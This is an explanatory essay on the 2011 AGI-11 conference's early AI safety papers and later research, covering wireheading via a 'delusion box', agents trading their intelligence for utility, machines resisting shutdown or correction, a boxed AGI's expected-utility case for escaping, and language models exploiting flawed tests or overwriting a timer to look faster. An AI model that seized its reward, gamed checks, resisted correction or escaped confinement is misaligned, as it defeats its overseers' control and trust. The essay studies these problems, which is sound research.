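# The AGI-11 conference at Google (2011) and its early AI safety papers

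## What was AGI-11, and who took part?

AGI-11, the Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, took place at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, from 3 to 6 August 2011. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with intelligence at least as broad as a human's. Most AI researchers in 2011 worked on programs for a single kind of task. The AGI conferences, which began in Memphis in 2008, were for the few who were trying to build AGI.

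The meeting is part of the history of AI safety because of five papers in its proceedings. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring wrote two of them, about agents that can alter their own inputs and code. Daniel Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Waser each wrote about the values a powerful machine should have, and they disagreed. All five papers concern how to make a very capable machine pursue what people want it to pursue, a problem later called AI alignment. The papers by Orseau, Ring and Dewey are among the first to treat it mathematically.

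### The people and the programme

Moshe Looks of Google Research chaired the conference. Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the leading AI textbook, sat on the local organising committee. The proceedings volume, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), also lists Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg on the programme committee. It gives their affiliation as the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience institute in London, though they had co-founded DeepMind the year before.

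The editors name five keynote speakers. Ernst Dickmanns had built robot cars in Bavaria in the 1980s, one of which drove itself at up to 96 km/h. Aaron Sloman spoke on the biological roots of mathematical ability, and Ed Boyden, a co-founder of optogenetics (controlling brain cells with light), spoke on tools for studying brain circuits. Zhongzhi Shi came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The editors name Norvig as the fifth, but AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists him only for opening remarks, shared with Looks, on Thursday evening.

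The conference sold out in July. With more than 200 registrations, it was the largest in the series so far, according to AGI-11's *Announcement* (2011). Ben Goertzel, a steering committee member who led work on an AGI design called OpenCog, reported in H+ Magazine that participants had noticed "less of an out-of-the-mainstream, wild-eyed maverick feel" than before, and more of a sense of "normal science". The Foresight Institute's *Report on Fourth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence published* quotes the passage. Goertzel was not a neutral observer, but a sold-out meeting at Google fits his description.

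The reviewers accepted 28 full papers and 26 short ones from 103 submissions. The table of contents has 51 entries, three fewer than that total, and judging by their titles, only the five papers above concern safety or values. Many of the others describe cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind that combine memory, attention and motivation. José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and their colleagues wrote about measuring the intelligence of people and machines on a common scale. Schmidhuber's laboratory contributed work on compression, curiosity and learning from reward, as well as a four-page paper, *On Fast Deep Nets for AGI Vision*, about the kind of neural network that would soon dominate the field.

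The safety papers also got little speaking time. Orseau and Ring presented both of theirs on the Saturday morning, in a session that fitted five papers into an hour. Dewey and Yudkowsky had posters on the Friday evening, among about two dozen others. (Yudkowsky's paper is called *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* in the programme and *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* in the printed volume.) Waser had a full paper in the proceedings but presented it at a workshop the day before the main sessions. Bill Hibbard, who took the third position in the dispute over values, had two posters, both on other subjects.

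Still, Orseau and Ring won the $1,000 Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize for the strongest contribution to AGI theory. According to the citation in AGI-11's *Prizes* (2011), their two papers helped connect the abstract mathematics of AGI to building such systems and placing them in the world. Tom Everitt, then at Stockholm University, was one of the students who received travel money from the same fund, and he later worked on the problem Orseau and Ring had raised.

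### The Singularity Institute and the ethics workshop

Yudkowsky and Dewey both belonged to the Singularity Institute, a research organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two more of its staff, Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, spoke at the conference, and MIRI (2014) later released transcripts of their talks. *Learning What to Value* thanks Salamon, Yudkowsky, Peter de Blanc and the conference chair, Moshe Looks, so the institute's staff had at least talked with him. The four staff members presented two posters and two short talks, which were a modest part of the four-day meeting but made up much of its material on safety.

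The talks were part of the Future of AGI Workshop, which every earlier AGI conference had also held in some form. AGI-11's *Workshops/Demos* (2011) listed talks of about ten minutes and panel discussions with plenty of audience participation. The first half, on the Thursday afternoon, was titled "Ethics of Advanced AGI". Goertzel introduced it, and eight talks followed in well under an hour and a half, then a 40-minute panel. The second half, on the wider future of the field, had its own panel. The organisers linked 17 recordings from the programme, including both halves of the workshop, but no transcript of either panel has been found.

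Steve Omohundro, of the company Omai Systems, spoke first. Omohundro assumed that people would need the help of AI systems to make advanced AI safe, and proposed to avoid the apparent circularity by working in stages. The slides, *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2011), start with deliberately limited systems and mathematical proofs that they run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources and shut down under specified conditions. Those systems help to design slightly less limited ones with stronger guarantees, and so on. Omohundro acknowledged that a proof about a machine is only as good as the model of the machine, and that nobody had designed the hardware of the day to be modelled so precisely.

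Salamon's first talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, was about a different route to safety, which was to copy a particular person's brain into software so exactly that the copy behaves as the person would. An emulation would at least start with human values. Emulation could also give researchers more time to work on safety. If one side in an arms race were four years ahead and could run emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, Salamon argued, they would have four thousand years to think about safety. But the research that leads to emulation (faster hardware, better brain imaging, computational neuroscience) also speeds up AI modelled loosely on the brain. Salamon did not know which would come first, and called this the most uncertain part of the plan. If brain-like AI arrives first, a push for emulation will have shortened the time available for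 safety work.

Other speakers saw different dangers. In *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Hibbard worried that the wealthy would be able to afford larger artificial minds, which would make them wealthier still, and expected this loop to leave most people out of social decisions altogether. On that view, the greatest threat is a superior intelligence that does serve somebody. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee talked about AGI driven by reward, and thought it could turn out constructive or devastating. Rapaport's *Can't we just talk?* summarises a later chapter in which Arel called AGI inevitable and named a combination of deep learning and reinforcement learning among the techniques involved. Goertzel and Joel Pitt doubted that anyone could ever guarantee a friendly AGI. But in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), the published version of their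 talk, they reject the idea that this leaves only a choice between holding AGI back and plunging ahead blindly.

After the conference, Goertzel and the writer James Barrat emailed the participants two questions, and the 60 replies give a rough idea of what the wider audience believed. Nearly half expected AGI before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100, according to Mills's *AGI-11 survey*. About 85% thought it would be a net positive for humankind. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel had asked attendees of the 2009 conference a more complex set of questions, and Mills describes the results as fairly similar.

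These numbers are weak evidence. Fewer than a third of the registrants answered, each used their own definition of AGI, and people who come to an AGI conference presumably think AGI is feasible. The second question allowed only "true" or "false", so a person who expected a good outcome but saw a one-in-five chance of disaster would have counted as an optimist. Still, many respondents expected AGI within twenty years, so a shared belief that it was centuries away can't explain why there were so few safety papers.

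### What the papers take for granted

The safety papers use a few ideas from economics and computer science. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. At each time step, the agent acts and its environment returns an observation. The interaction history is the full record of actions and observations so far, and it is the only information the agent has for choosing its next action.

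The agent also needs a standard for comparing possible futures. In reinforcement learning, this standard is a number called the reward, which the agent receives as part of each observation. A designer might connect the reward to the score of a game, or to a button that a person presses when pleased. The agent acts to make its total reward as large as possible.

A utility function is more general. It assigns a value to each possible history or outcome, and the agent tries to bring about the ones with high values. Adding up the rewards in a history is one such function. The difference matters because reward comes in through the agent's own senses, so an agent with control over its senses could feed itself whatever reward it liked. Ring and Orseau's "delusion box" models this situation.

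Since actions have uncertain results, the agent multiplies the utility of each result by its probability and adds these up. The sum is the action's expected utility, and a rational agent, in the sense economists took from John von Neumann, picks the action with the highest sum. Salamon's second talk had a good example. An AGI confined to a box has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20% chance that its keepers catch it and shut it down. If it stays put and cooperates, it gets a modest reward for certain. It should try to escape if

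0.8 × U(universe) + 0.2 × U(shutdown) > U(reward).

Salamon gave only the odds, so this example uses made-up utilities of 100 for getting the universe and 0 for being shut down. An escape attempt then has an expected utility of 80. The AGI would try to escape if the promised reward were worth 50 to it, but would stay in the box if the reward were worth 90.

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon pointed out that a machine whose goal takes few resources to satisfy would prefer a certain trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it. The idea was mostly Shulman's, who went further in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, arguing that very different utility functions should, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, all lead to this kind of caution about resources. If so, people could offer resources even to a machine with alien goals in exchange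 for good behavior. Salamon acknowledged that the machine would have to believe humans will keep the bargain, and that the bargain fails once the machine's chance of escaping exceeds the chance that they will.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) revives the proposal. It argues for training AI systems to prefer, say, a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, so that misaligned ones would settle for modest payments. Shulman had relied mainly on caution that arises by itself, with deliberate design as a supplement, while the newer proposal relies mainly on training. The newer approach seems safer because it does not depend on a claim about what most possible goals have in common.

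An expected-utility calculation needs probabilities, but an agent that knows nothing about its environment has no obvious way to choose them. Marcus Hutter, who was on AGI-11's steering committee, had proposed an answer with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement-learning agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It discards the programs that contradict its history and weights the rest by simplicity. A program q of |q| bits starts with weight 2^(−|q|), so each extra bit halves the weight.

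Suppose an agent has pressed a switch ten times and a light has come on every time. One program that fits this history turns the light on at every press, and another turns it on for ten presses and never again. AIXI applies a numerical form of Occam's razor, giving shorter programs more weight. The second program has to store the number ten and an instruction to change, and if that takes eight more bits, AIXI gives it 1/256 of the weight of the first.

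Orseau and Ring built their agents on the same plan. They write h for a history, u(h) for its utility, ρ for the agent's probabilities, and w for a discount on utility that lies further in the future. The value of a history is then

v(h) = w·u(h) + the largest v(ha) over all actions a,

and the value of taking action a after that history is

v(ha) = the sum, over all observations o, of ρ(o | ha) × v(hao).

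In words, the value of a history is its own utility plus the value of the best action now available, and the value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to. Each equation refers to the other, so the calculation runs forward through every possible future. With a different utility function u, the same two equations describe an agent with a different aim, which let Orseau and Ring compare several kinds of agent within one framework.

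No one can build AIXI because it is uncomputable, meaning that no program could finish the calculation, however long it ran. Even for a finite version, the number of steps grows very quickly. Omohundro estimated in his slides that exact planning takes about N × S^N × A^N steps, for N moments, S possible sensations and A possible actions. With two of each and only 50 moments, that is more than 10^31 steps. Orseau and Ring used uncomputable agents anyway, because only such agents can be sure of finding the best strategy. Any fault that remains in an agent with unlimited computing power can't be fixed by adding more.

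The worry rested on two older arguments. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, observed that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Salamon's emulation talk listed this kind of self-improvement as one of four reasons AGI might bring rapid change. The other three don't require redesigning the software: people can copy it across every available computer, they can run it on faster hardware, and many copies of one mind can coordinate more easily than many different people.

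Omohundro had presented the second argument at the first AGI conference, in 2008, and explained it again at AGI-11 using a chess-playing robot whose utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats. If someone offers to reprogram the robot to play checkers, it will resist, because it judges the change by its current utility function and would beat hardly any chess players afterward. By the same reasoning, it will resist being switched off, acquire more resources, copy itself and improve its own algorithms. These aims are not in its utility function, but they help it win at chess and would help with nearly any other goal. Combined with Good's argument, this suggests that a self-improving machine may keep its initial goals while becoming far harder to correct, which is why Yudkowsky, Waser and Hibbard cared so much about what those goals should be.

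Omohundro stated the conclusions as theorems, which assume that the utility function is about the environment, that changing oneself reduces utility, that actions are effective but have a cost, and that the mind sits outside the environment it acts on. Orseau and Ring open their first paper by calling the last assumption unrealistic. A real machine is part of the world, so its code is stored somewhere the world can read it, and the machine may be able to rewrite it. Their test case, the Simpleton Gambit, offers such a machine all the utility it could ever have in exchange for its intelligence.

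## Would an intelligent agent tamper with its own inputs or code?

Whether a machine would accept that offer depends on what it values, so Orseau and Ring present it to several agents that differ only in their utility functions and in how far ahead they look.

The reinforcement-learning agent's utility at each step is the reward it has just received, a number between 0 and 1. The goal-seeking agent scores 1 when its observations show that it has reached a particular goal, and 0 otherwise. It can score only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation.

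The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs that still fit its history, so it gains most when an observation contradicts the programs it thought most likely. Its goal is nearly the opposite of the prediction seeker's, although the two sound similar. The knowledge seeker would learn nothing from a blank wall, which would suit the prediction seeker perfectly.

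Orseau and Ring compare these four with a survival agent, which scores 1 for each step at which it still has its original code. They also imagine an "optimal" version of each learning agent that already knows the true environment. Some of their conclusions hold only for these optimal versions.

### The Simpleton Gambit

*Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, by Orseau and Ring, is the first paper in the volume that Schmidhuber and colleagues edited. It divides the agent into its code, which is a text stored in the world, and an imaginary machine that runs the code instantly, however much computation it needs. At each step the code outputs an action and the code for the next step, so the agent can rewrite itself completely.

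An agent's freedom to rewrite its own code makes no difference as long as nothing else can see the code. The agent predicts what each rewritten version would do and judges the result by its current utility function, so it rejects any version that would produce less utility. It doesn't need to install a better version, because it can simulate that version and copy its actions.

The situation changes when the environment can read the agent's code, because it can then reward the agent for changing that code. In Orseau and Ring's story, a famous scientist you trust completely offers you an operation that will make you happy forever but leave you "as intelligent as a stone". The operation has a small chance of going wrong. In the formal version, the agent must replace itself with a simpleton, a program that takes the same action forever.

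The reinforcement learner accepts once it is confident enough that the offer is genuine. The goal seeker accepts if it has tried everything else and the operation looks like the only way to its goal. The optimal prediction seeker accepts at once if the world becomes easy to predict afterward. A learning prediction seeker makes only a limited number of errors, and by the time it understands the offer, it may predict well enough without it. The survival agent can't receive the offer, since no change to its code could give it maximum utility.

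The knowledge seeker accepts too, if the environment will show complicated things to a simpleton and only dull ones to an intelligent agent. This is an odd way to gain knowledge, because the simpleton would understand nothing it saw. But the agent's utility depends only on how many programs its history rules out, and that history keeps growing even if the agent can't understand it.

The usual definition of an optimal learner also fails under the gambit. An agent that always refuses will miss out when the offer is genuine, and one that accepts a false offer may get nothing forever because it no longer has the intelligence to recover. Orseau and Ring looked for a replacement definition but found none without problems.

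### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau give the agents a different temptation, a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the environment. Each action includes a small program that the box applies to the next observation before the agent receives it. The box represents any way an agent could control its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

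The reinforcement learner can set the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't know for certain that the box exists, so let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to that, and let r be its average reward if it behaves honestly. Trying to use the box is worth at least P(DB) × 1 per step, since it pays in full if the box exists. Behaving honestly is worth at most P(DB) × r + (1 − P(DB)) × 1, which generously assumes a perfect reward in every world without a box. The agent is certain to use the box when

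P(DB) > P(DB) × r + 1 − P(DB), which simplifies to P(DB) > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that earns no reward without tampering (r = 0) will use the box once it is more than 50% sure that the box exists. The threshold rises to 67% with r = 0.5 and 91% with r = 0.9, because an agent that already earns more reward has more to lose. The same formula, with P(DB) replaced by the probability that the offer is genuine, gives the threshold at which the reinforcement learner accepts the Simpleton Gambit.

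These thresholds are upper limits, and a real agent might try the box at a lower confidence. For example, if honest behavior earns 0.5 whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt earns nothing, the threshold falls from 67% to 50%. However, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become as confident as the argument requires. An agent that never experiments with its own reward channel might not become that confident.

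The goal seeker will use the box at an even lower P(DB). If the box can display the goal in three steps and really reaching it takes ten, P(DB) only has to exceed 2^(3−10), which is less than 1%. The prediction seeker programs the box to show it something predictable. Both agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world, whereas the reinforcement learner can fake its reward and leave its other observations alone.

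Only the knowledge seeker avoids constant use of the box. It wrote the box's program, so the output can't surprise it or help it tell one possible outside world from another. The agent might try the box to find out how the box works, but after that it learns more by looking at the world.

Later theorists have built on the result for reward-seeking agents. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) cites Ring and Orseau for the claim that AIXI would eventually resort to "reward hijacking", and proposes a different agent meant to lose any interest in gaining power.

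### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far, nothing can harm the agents while they use the box. Ring and Orseau next let the environment write to the agent's code as well as read it, so it can now damage or replace the agent. This can make a survival agent too cautious. Suppose the environment erases the agent's code for one step whenever the agent tries a certain action, then restores it. The agent will eventually stop trying that action, and will never find out if it later becomes harmless.

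A reinforcement learner with a delusion box can give itself maximum reward as long as it controls the box. The optimal learner therefore behaves exactly like the optimal survival agent under special conditions. One is that the environment can only leave the agent's code alone or turn it into a simpleton, which sets the box to deliver zero reward. Another is that the box can fake the reward while passing on everything else, so that the agent can still see threats coming. The agent then gets a reward of 1 when its code is intact and 0 when it isn't, which is the survival agent's utility function.

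Ring and Orseau think that this holds more generally, "under reasonable circumstances", but they argue only for the special case. If they are right, a machine that has seized its own reward has a reason to stop people from switching it off or repairing it, so it could be dangerous even though it seeks nothing else from the world. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal seeker might protect itself by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and the same methods would work for a reinforcement learner.

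| Agent | Simpleton Gambit | Delusion box | If the world can rewrite its code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Accepts | Uses it | Acts as a survival agent in the special case |
| Goal-seeking | Accepts for some goals | Uses it | Depends on the goal and the danger |
| Prediction-seeking | Optimal version accepts; learner unclear | Uses it | Similar to a survival agent, but the box blinds it to threats |
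| Knowledge-seeking | Accepts | Avoids constant use | Protects its code so that it can keep learning |
| Survival | Offer is contradictory | Avoids it in most environments | Protects its code, and may stop exploring |

### Is a knowledge seeker the best design?

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an AGI, which is more than their argument supports. They call their results "statements" and back them with "arguments" because full proofs would have needed more formalism and space. Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent and the delusion box covers only the optimal version of the agent, and they simply expect the learning version to behave similarly.

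The knowledge seeker also fails the test in the companion paper. It resists the box because it can't learn from a program it wrote itself, but the gambit offers new observations from outside, and the agent will give up its intelligence to get them. Random noise might attract it too. The framework treats every environment as a deterministic program, so each coin flip rules out about half of the remaining possibilities, and an agent could watch coin flips forever and count each one as new knowledge.

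Ring and Orseau showed that the knowledge-seeking agent stays interested in the real world, but that falls far short of making it safe. The biggest problem is that an agent can behave exactly as its designers specified and still be terrible for everyone else. People count in this agent's utility function only as a source of observations. If it could learn more by taking a city apart than by leaving it alone, it would have no reason to spare the city.

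### When is self-modification harmless?

Tom Everitt, who had a student travel grant at AGI-11, worked on a more exact answer with colleagues at the Australian National University. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan et al., 2016) compares three ways for an agent to evaluate its future. In the paper's example, a chess program discovers a bug that lets it replace its own utility function with one that always returns 1.

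A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have then, so it makes the change and gets a perfect score. An "ignorant" agent doesn't consider that changing itself will change its later actions, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts how its future self will behave, but judges the result by its current utility function. It sees that its future self would stop trying to win at chess, so it leaves the utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts out optimal will make only harmless modifications.

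This seems to contradict the Simpleton Gambit, since Orseau and Ring's agents are realistic in the same sense and most of them accept the gambit. The results differ because Everitt and colleagues assume that what the agent observes can't depend on how it has modified itself, which rules out an environment that reads the agent's code and rewards changes to it. Such environments could plausibly arise. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, point out that an AGI whose goals others can partly observe might change them to bargain, make credible promises or resist blackmail.

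The theorem doesn't cover the delusion box either. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess program might still tamper with the chessboard software so that it reports wins. A realistic agent also protects its utility function even when its designers specified that function wrongly, so it will resist their attempts to correct it.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point at which an agent stops receiving observations. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can add up to less than 1, and they interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. Death is then mathematically equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment and receives rewards between 0 and 1 will avoid certain death, because no outcome has a lower value. If the designers shift the scale so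 that all rewards are negative, the same agent will seek death, although such a shift normally doesn't change a reinforcement learner's behavior.

The survival drive in Ring and Orseau's special case also depends on the reward scale, since the simpleton's reward of 0 is the lowest possible. Martin and colleagues suggest using this dependence as a safety device, to make an agent that destroys itself once it becomes able to. They admit that a suicidal agent would bring its own risks.

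They also proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, on the path it actually follows, shrinks toward zero whatever the true risk. The agent can never observe its own death, so it only collects evidence of safety. Suppose it starts by giving equal weight to a safe environment and to an otherwise identical one with a 10% chance of death at each step. After surviving 50 steps, it gives the safe environment nearly 200 times the weight of the dangerous one, although only about one agent in 200 would last that long in the dangerous one. AIXI may still believe that it would die if it did something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

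### Do trained systems want reward?

All of these agents maximise expected utility by definition. Developers today instead train neural networks and use reward to adjust them. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that such training need not produce an agent that wants reward. Reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can, the reward strengthens the robot's habits of noticing, grabbing and throwing away trash. It would strengthen thoughts about the button only if the robot was already acting on them.

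If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But this would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects trash, which is bad by its present values. This is close to Omohundro's argument about the chess robot that refuses to play checkers. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubts that real training makes systems more like AIXI as they get more intelligent. Real agents don't try every possible action, so they may never discover how rewarding it is to tamper with the reward.

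Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach the opposite conclusion about an advanced agent that has to learn what its goal is. People send it a large reward when they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent can infer that its goal is to bring about such a state, or that its goal is to have the reward sent. Both explanations fit everything it has seen, and no later observation can refute the second, because every reward it gets has been sent. Such an agent has an incentive to take control of how the reward is sent. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival.

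The two sides disagree mainly about what training produces. Cohen and colleagues assume it produces an agent that forms hypotheses about its reward and plans to get as much of it as possible. Turner expects a network with habits and values that reward has shaped but that may have little to do with reward itself. On present evidence, Turner's account seems closer to how current systems work, but it may not hold for later ones. Turner's argument was about simple training methods that don't build in planning, and a network trained with one can still learn to plan.

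Turner has also withdrawn part of the case, conceding in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that this training could strengthen. Turner has come to consider reward-seeking more likely since 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

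### Reward hacking in language models

Language models often get high scores without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. Most commonly, the model exploits a flawed test. Ring and Orseau gave the example of a robot that is rewarded for moving forward without hitting anything and learns to drive in circles. The reward signal works as designed, but it is a poor measure of what the designers wanted. In wireheading, by contrast, the agent takes control of the signal itself.

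Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models 20 hard problems from large open-source projects, three times each. Gui had removed the real solutions and blocked internet access, but nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui thinks they learned this in training environments where the answers were accessible. That would fit Turner's account, since a habit rewarded in training would have persisted after the reward was gone.

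Models vary in how often they exploit flaws. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages the behavior, though one pair of models isn't enough to establish that.

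Africa and Ting (2025) tested a closer match to the delusion box in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two small models on three tasks and had them grade their own answers. When the grade was the reward, one model's reward for summarising news articles rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. When the models graded themselves but the grade didn't affect the reward, they still overrated their summaries, but by much less.

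The experiment shows that training will push a model toward controlling its reward when doing so is easy. It doesn't show that the model wanted reward, or even understood where reward came from, because training would strengthen behavior that earned high grades in either case. The models also didn't have to seize control of the reward signal, because the researchers gave it to them.

There is less evidence of models taking control of their own reward functions. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model toward rewriting its reward function, but the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. It is not always clear, though, what counts as part of the reward function. A commenter on Turner's follow-up mentions a model that was told to make a program run faster and overwrote the timer instead. Another commenter replied that the timer, like a camera, is an input to the reward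 function and not part of it. Ring and Orseau would probably still have called this a delusion box, because the model changed the measurement without making the program faster.

Behavior alone can't reveal the motive either. The model may have been seeking reward, trying to finish the task as worded, or repeating a habit that had worked before. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats such habits as a substantially different threat from models that seek reward, or that seek influence once deployed. The remedies differ too. Better tests can remove a habit of exploiting bad ones, but Africa and Ting argue that preventing wireheading requires giving the system no control over its reward signal. Even that might not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating its grades to influence whether people deploy it.

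## What could a machine pursue instead of reward?

In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed giving the machine a goal other than reward. Like Orseau and Ring, he starts from the fact that a real machine is part of the world. In theory, an agent is a function that takes an interaction history and returns an action. Dewey's "agent implementation" is a physical machine that computes this function for as long as nothing damages or alters it. AIXI chooses actions on the assumption that it will keep maximising reward, but an agent implementation can't assume this, so it has to predict its own future decisions as it predicts everything else.

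Dewey argues that a reinforcement learner's goal is always to get reward, and that rewards don't teach it a different one. It does what people want only until it finds an easier way to get reward, and blocking the easier ways gets harder as the machine gets smarter. Like Ring and Orseau, Dewey expects a machine that has taken control of its reward to guard against interference. Unlike a drug user, who eventually has enough, it would also keep collecting energy and space.

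Dewey compares three decision rules. Each calculates the expected value of an action a by scoring every complete history h that might follow it and weighting that score by the history's probability, P(h | a). The rules differ only in how they score each history.

Reinforcement learner: value of a = the sum over h of P(h | a) × (the rewards still to come in h)

Observation-utility maximiser: value of a = the sum over h of P(h | a) × U(h)

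Value learner: value of a = the sum over h of P₁(h | a) × [the sum over U of P₂(U | h) × U(h)]

The reinforcement learner scores a history only by its reward numbers, so a reward of 1 counts as good even if the camera shows the room on fire. The observation-utility maximiser has a fixed utility function U that can use the whole history, including the fire. The value learner is uncertain which utility function is right, so it averages over a pool of them, weighting each by its probability P₂ given the history.

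### Would a fixed utility function stop the tampering?

Dewey thinks an observation-utility maximiser would leave its utility function and memories alone, because it judges any change by its current goal, as Omohundro's chess robot does. Sensor tampering is harder to rule out, because an agent that wants a clean room could put a photograph of one in front of its camera. But its history would then contain evidence of the tampering, and a properly designed utility function would no longer rely on the camera.

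The proposal depends almost entirely on the function being "properly designed." Such a function has to infer from a long record of raw observations what probably happened in the world, including in places the agent never saw. It also has to account for unreliable sensors and distinguish any two outcomes that people value differently. Whoever writes it must therefore solve much of perception and ethics beforehand. A function that just counts clean-looking camera images also fits Dewey's second rule, and an agent with that function would use the photograph to fool its camera.

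In an April 2011 draft, which used the name "O-maximizer" for an observation-utility maximiser, Dewey pointed out that any agent can be described as one. Take any agent A, and let U be 1 for histories in which every action is the one A would have taken, and 0 for all others. An agent that maximises this U behaves exactly like A, even if A is a reinforcement learner that has seized control of its own reward. Critics called the construction empty because one has to know what A will do before writing down the utility function, and they were right that it predicts nothing. But since every agent fits the description, one cannot judge whether a machine is safe from the fact that it is an observation-utility maximiser. The published paper omits the construction.

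Tim Tyler (2011) recommended the draft in a Usenet thread, where Curt Welch replied that some piece of hardware has to calculate the utility, and that a clever enough agent could alter that hardware. Dewey's argument about rewriting U answers this objection for a machine that uses U to compare futures, but not for one that just tries to get a high number out of its utility calculator. A careless builder could easily make the second kind.

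Bill Hibbard submitted *Model-based Utility Functions* on 1 September 2011, less than a month after the conference, as a reply to Dewey and to Ring and Orseau. Hibbard's agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, then computes utility from that model. In one of the paper's two examples, the agent can overwrite its own observations, much as it could with a delusion box. But its utility depends on a part of the environment that it has to infer from those observations. Faking them would make that part harder to predict, so the agent doesn't do it.

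The designers still have to define a utility function in terms of a model the agent hasn't learned yet. They can only supply descriptions, such as one of a person, for the agent to match to something in the model it learns. If the model is wrong, or the description fits mannequins as well as people, the agent will look after the wrong things. Hibbard accepted that this approach couldn't work in every conceivable environment, but thought it should work for machines built to act in the physical world.

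The argument also has a gap, which Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Sensors are part of the world, so the agent's model includes them. A utility function could therefore assign high utility to the reward sensor reading 1, and an agent with that function would rig the sensor. Hibbard's design is safe only if utility depends on the rest of the world and ignores the sensors' state. Even so, the Singularity Institute adopted the general idea. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* sets reward maximisers aside and assumes that an advanced AI would have a utility function over states of affairs, citing both Dewey and Hibbard.

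### Can a value learner rig its own lessons?

The value learner is meant to spare designers from writing the whole utility function. They decide what counts as evidence about the goal, and the agent learns the rest. But as *Value learners & wireheading* observes, the sum in square brackets gives each history a single number, which makes it a utility function. The value learner is therefore an observation-utility maximiser whose designers have written U indirectly, through P₂.

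So a great deal depends on P₂, and Dewey says little about it beyond calling its design "crucial and non-trivial". In a footnote, he reassures readers that the agent can't purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function as long as P₂ obeys the axioms of probability.

Suppose a machine's correct goal is either an easy one or a hard one, and the machine gives each a 50% probability. Pursuing the easy goal is worth 10 if it is correct, pursuing the hard goal is worth 1 if it is correct, and pursuing the wrong goal is worth nothing. If the machine asks its owner an honest question, it will learn which goal is correct and pursue it, so its expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. It could instead ask a leading question, to which the owner will say "easy" whatever the truth. A well-built machine would treat that answer as uninformative and keep its probabilities at 50%. It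 would then pursue the easy goal, with an expected value of only 0.5 × 10 = 5, so it prefers to ask the honest question.

Now suppose the designers wrote a simpler P₂, under which the answer "easy" always makes the easy goal certain. The leading question is then worth 10, so the machine will ask it. This doesn't break the axioms of probability, since P₂ still adds up to 1 after every answer. The problem is that the answer is forced under P₁ but counts as evidence about the goal under P₂. Dewey's footnote holds only if P₁ and P₂ come from one model of the world, in which the machine's questions can't change which goal is right.

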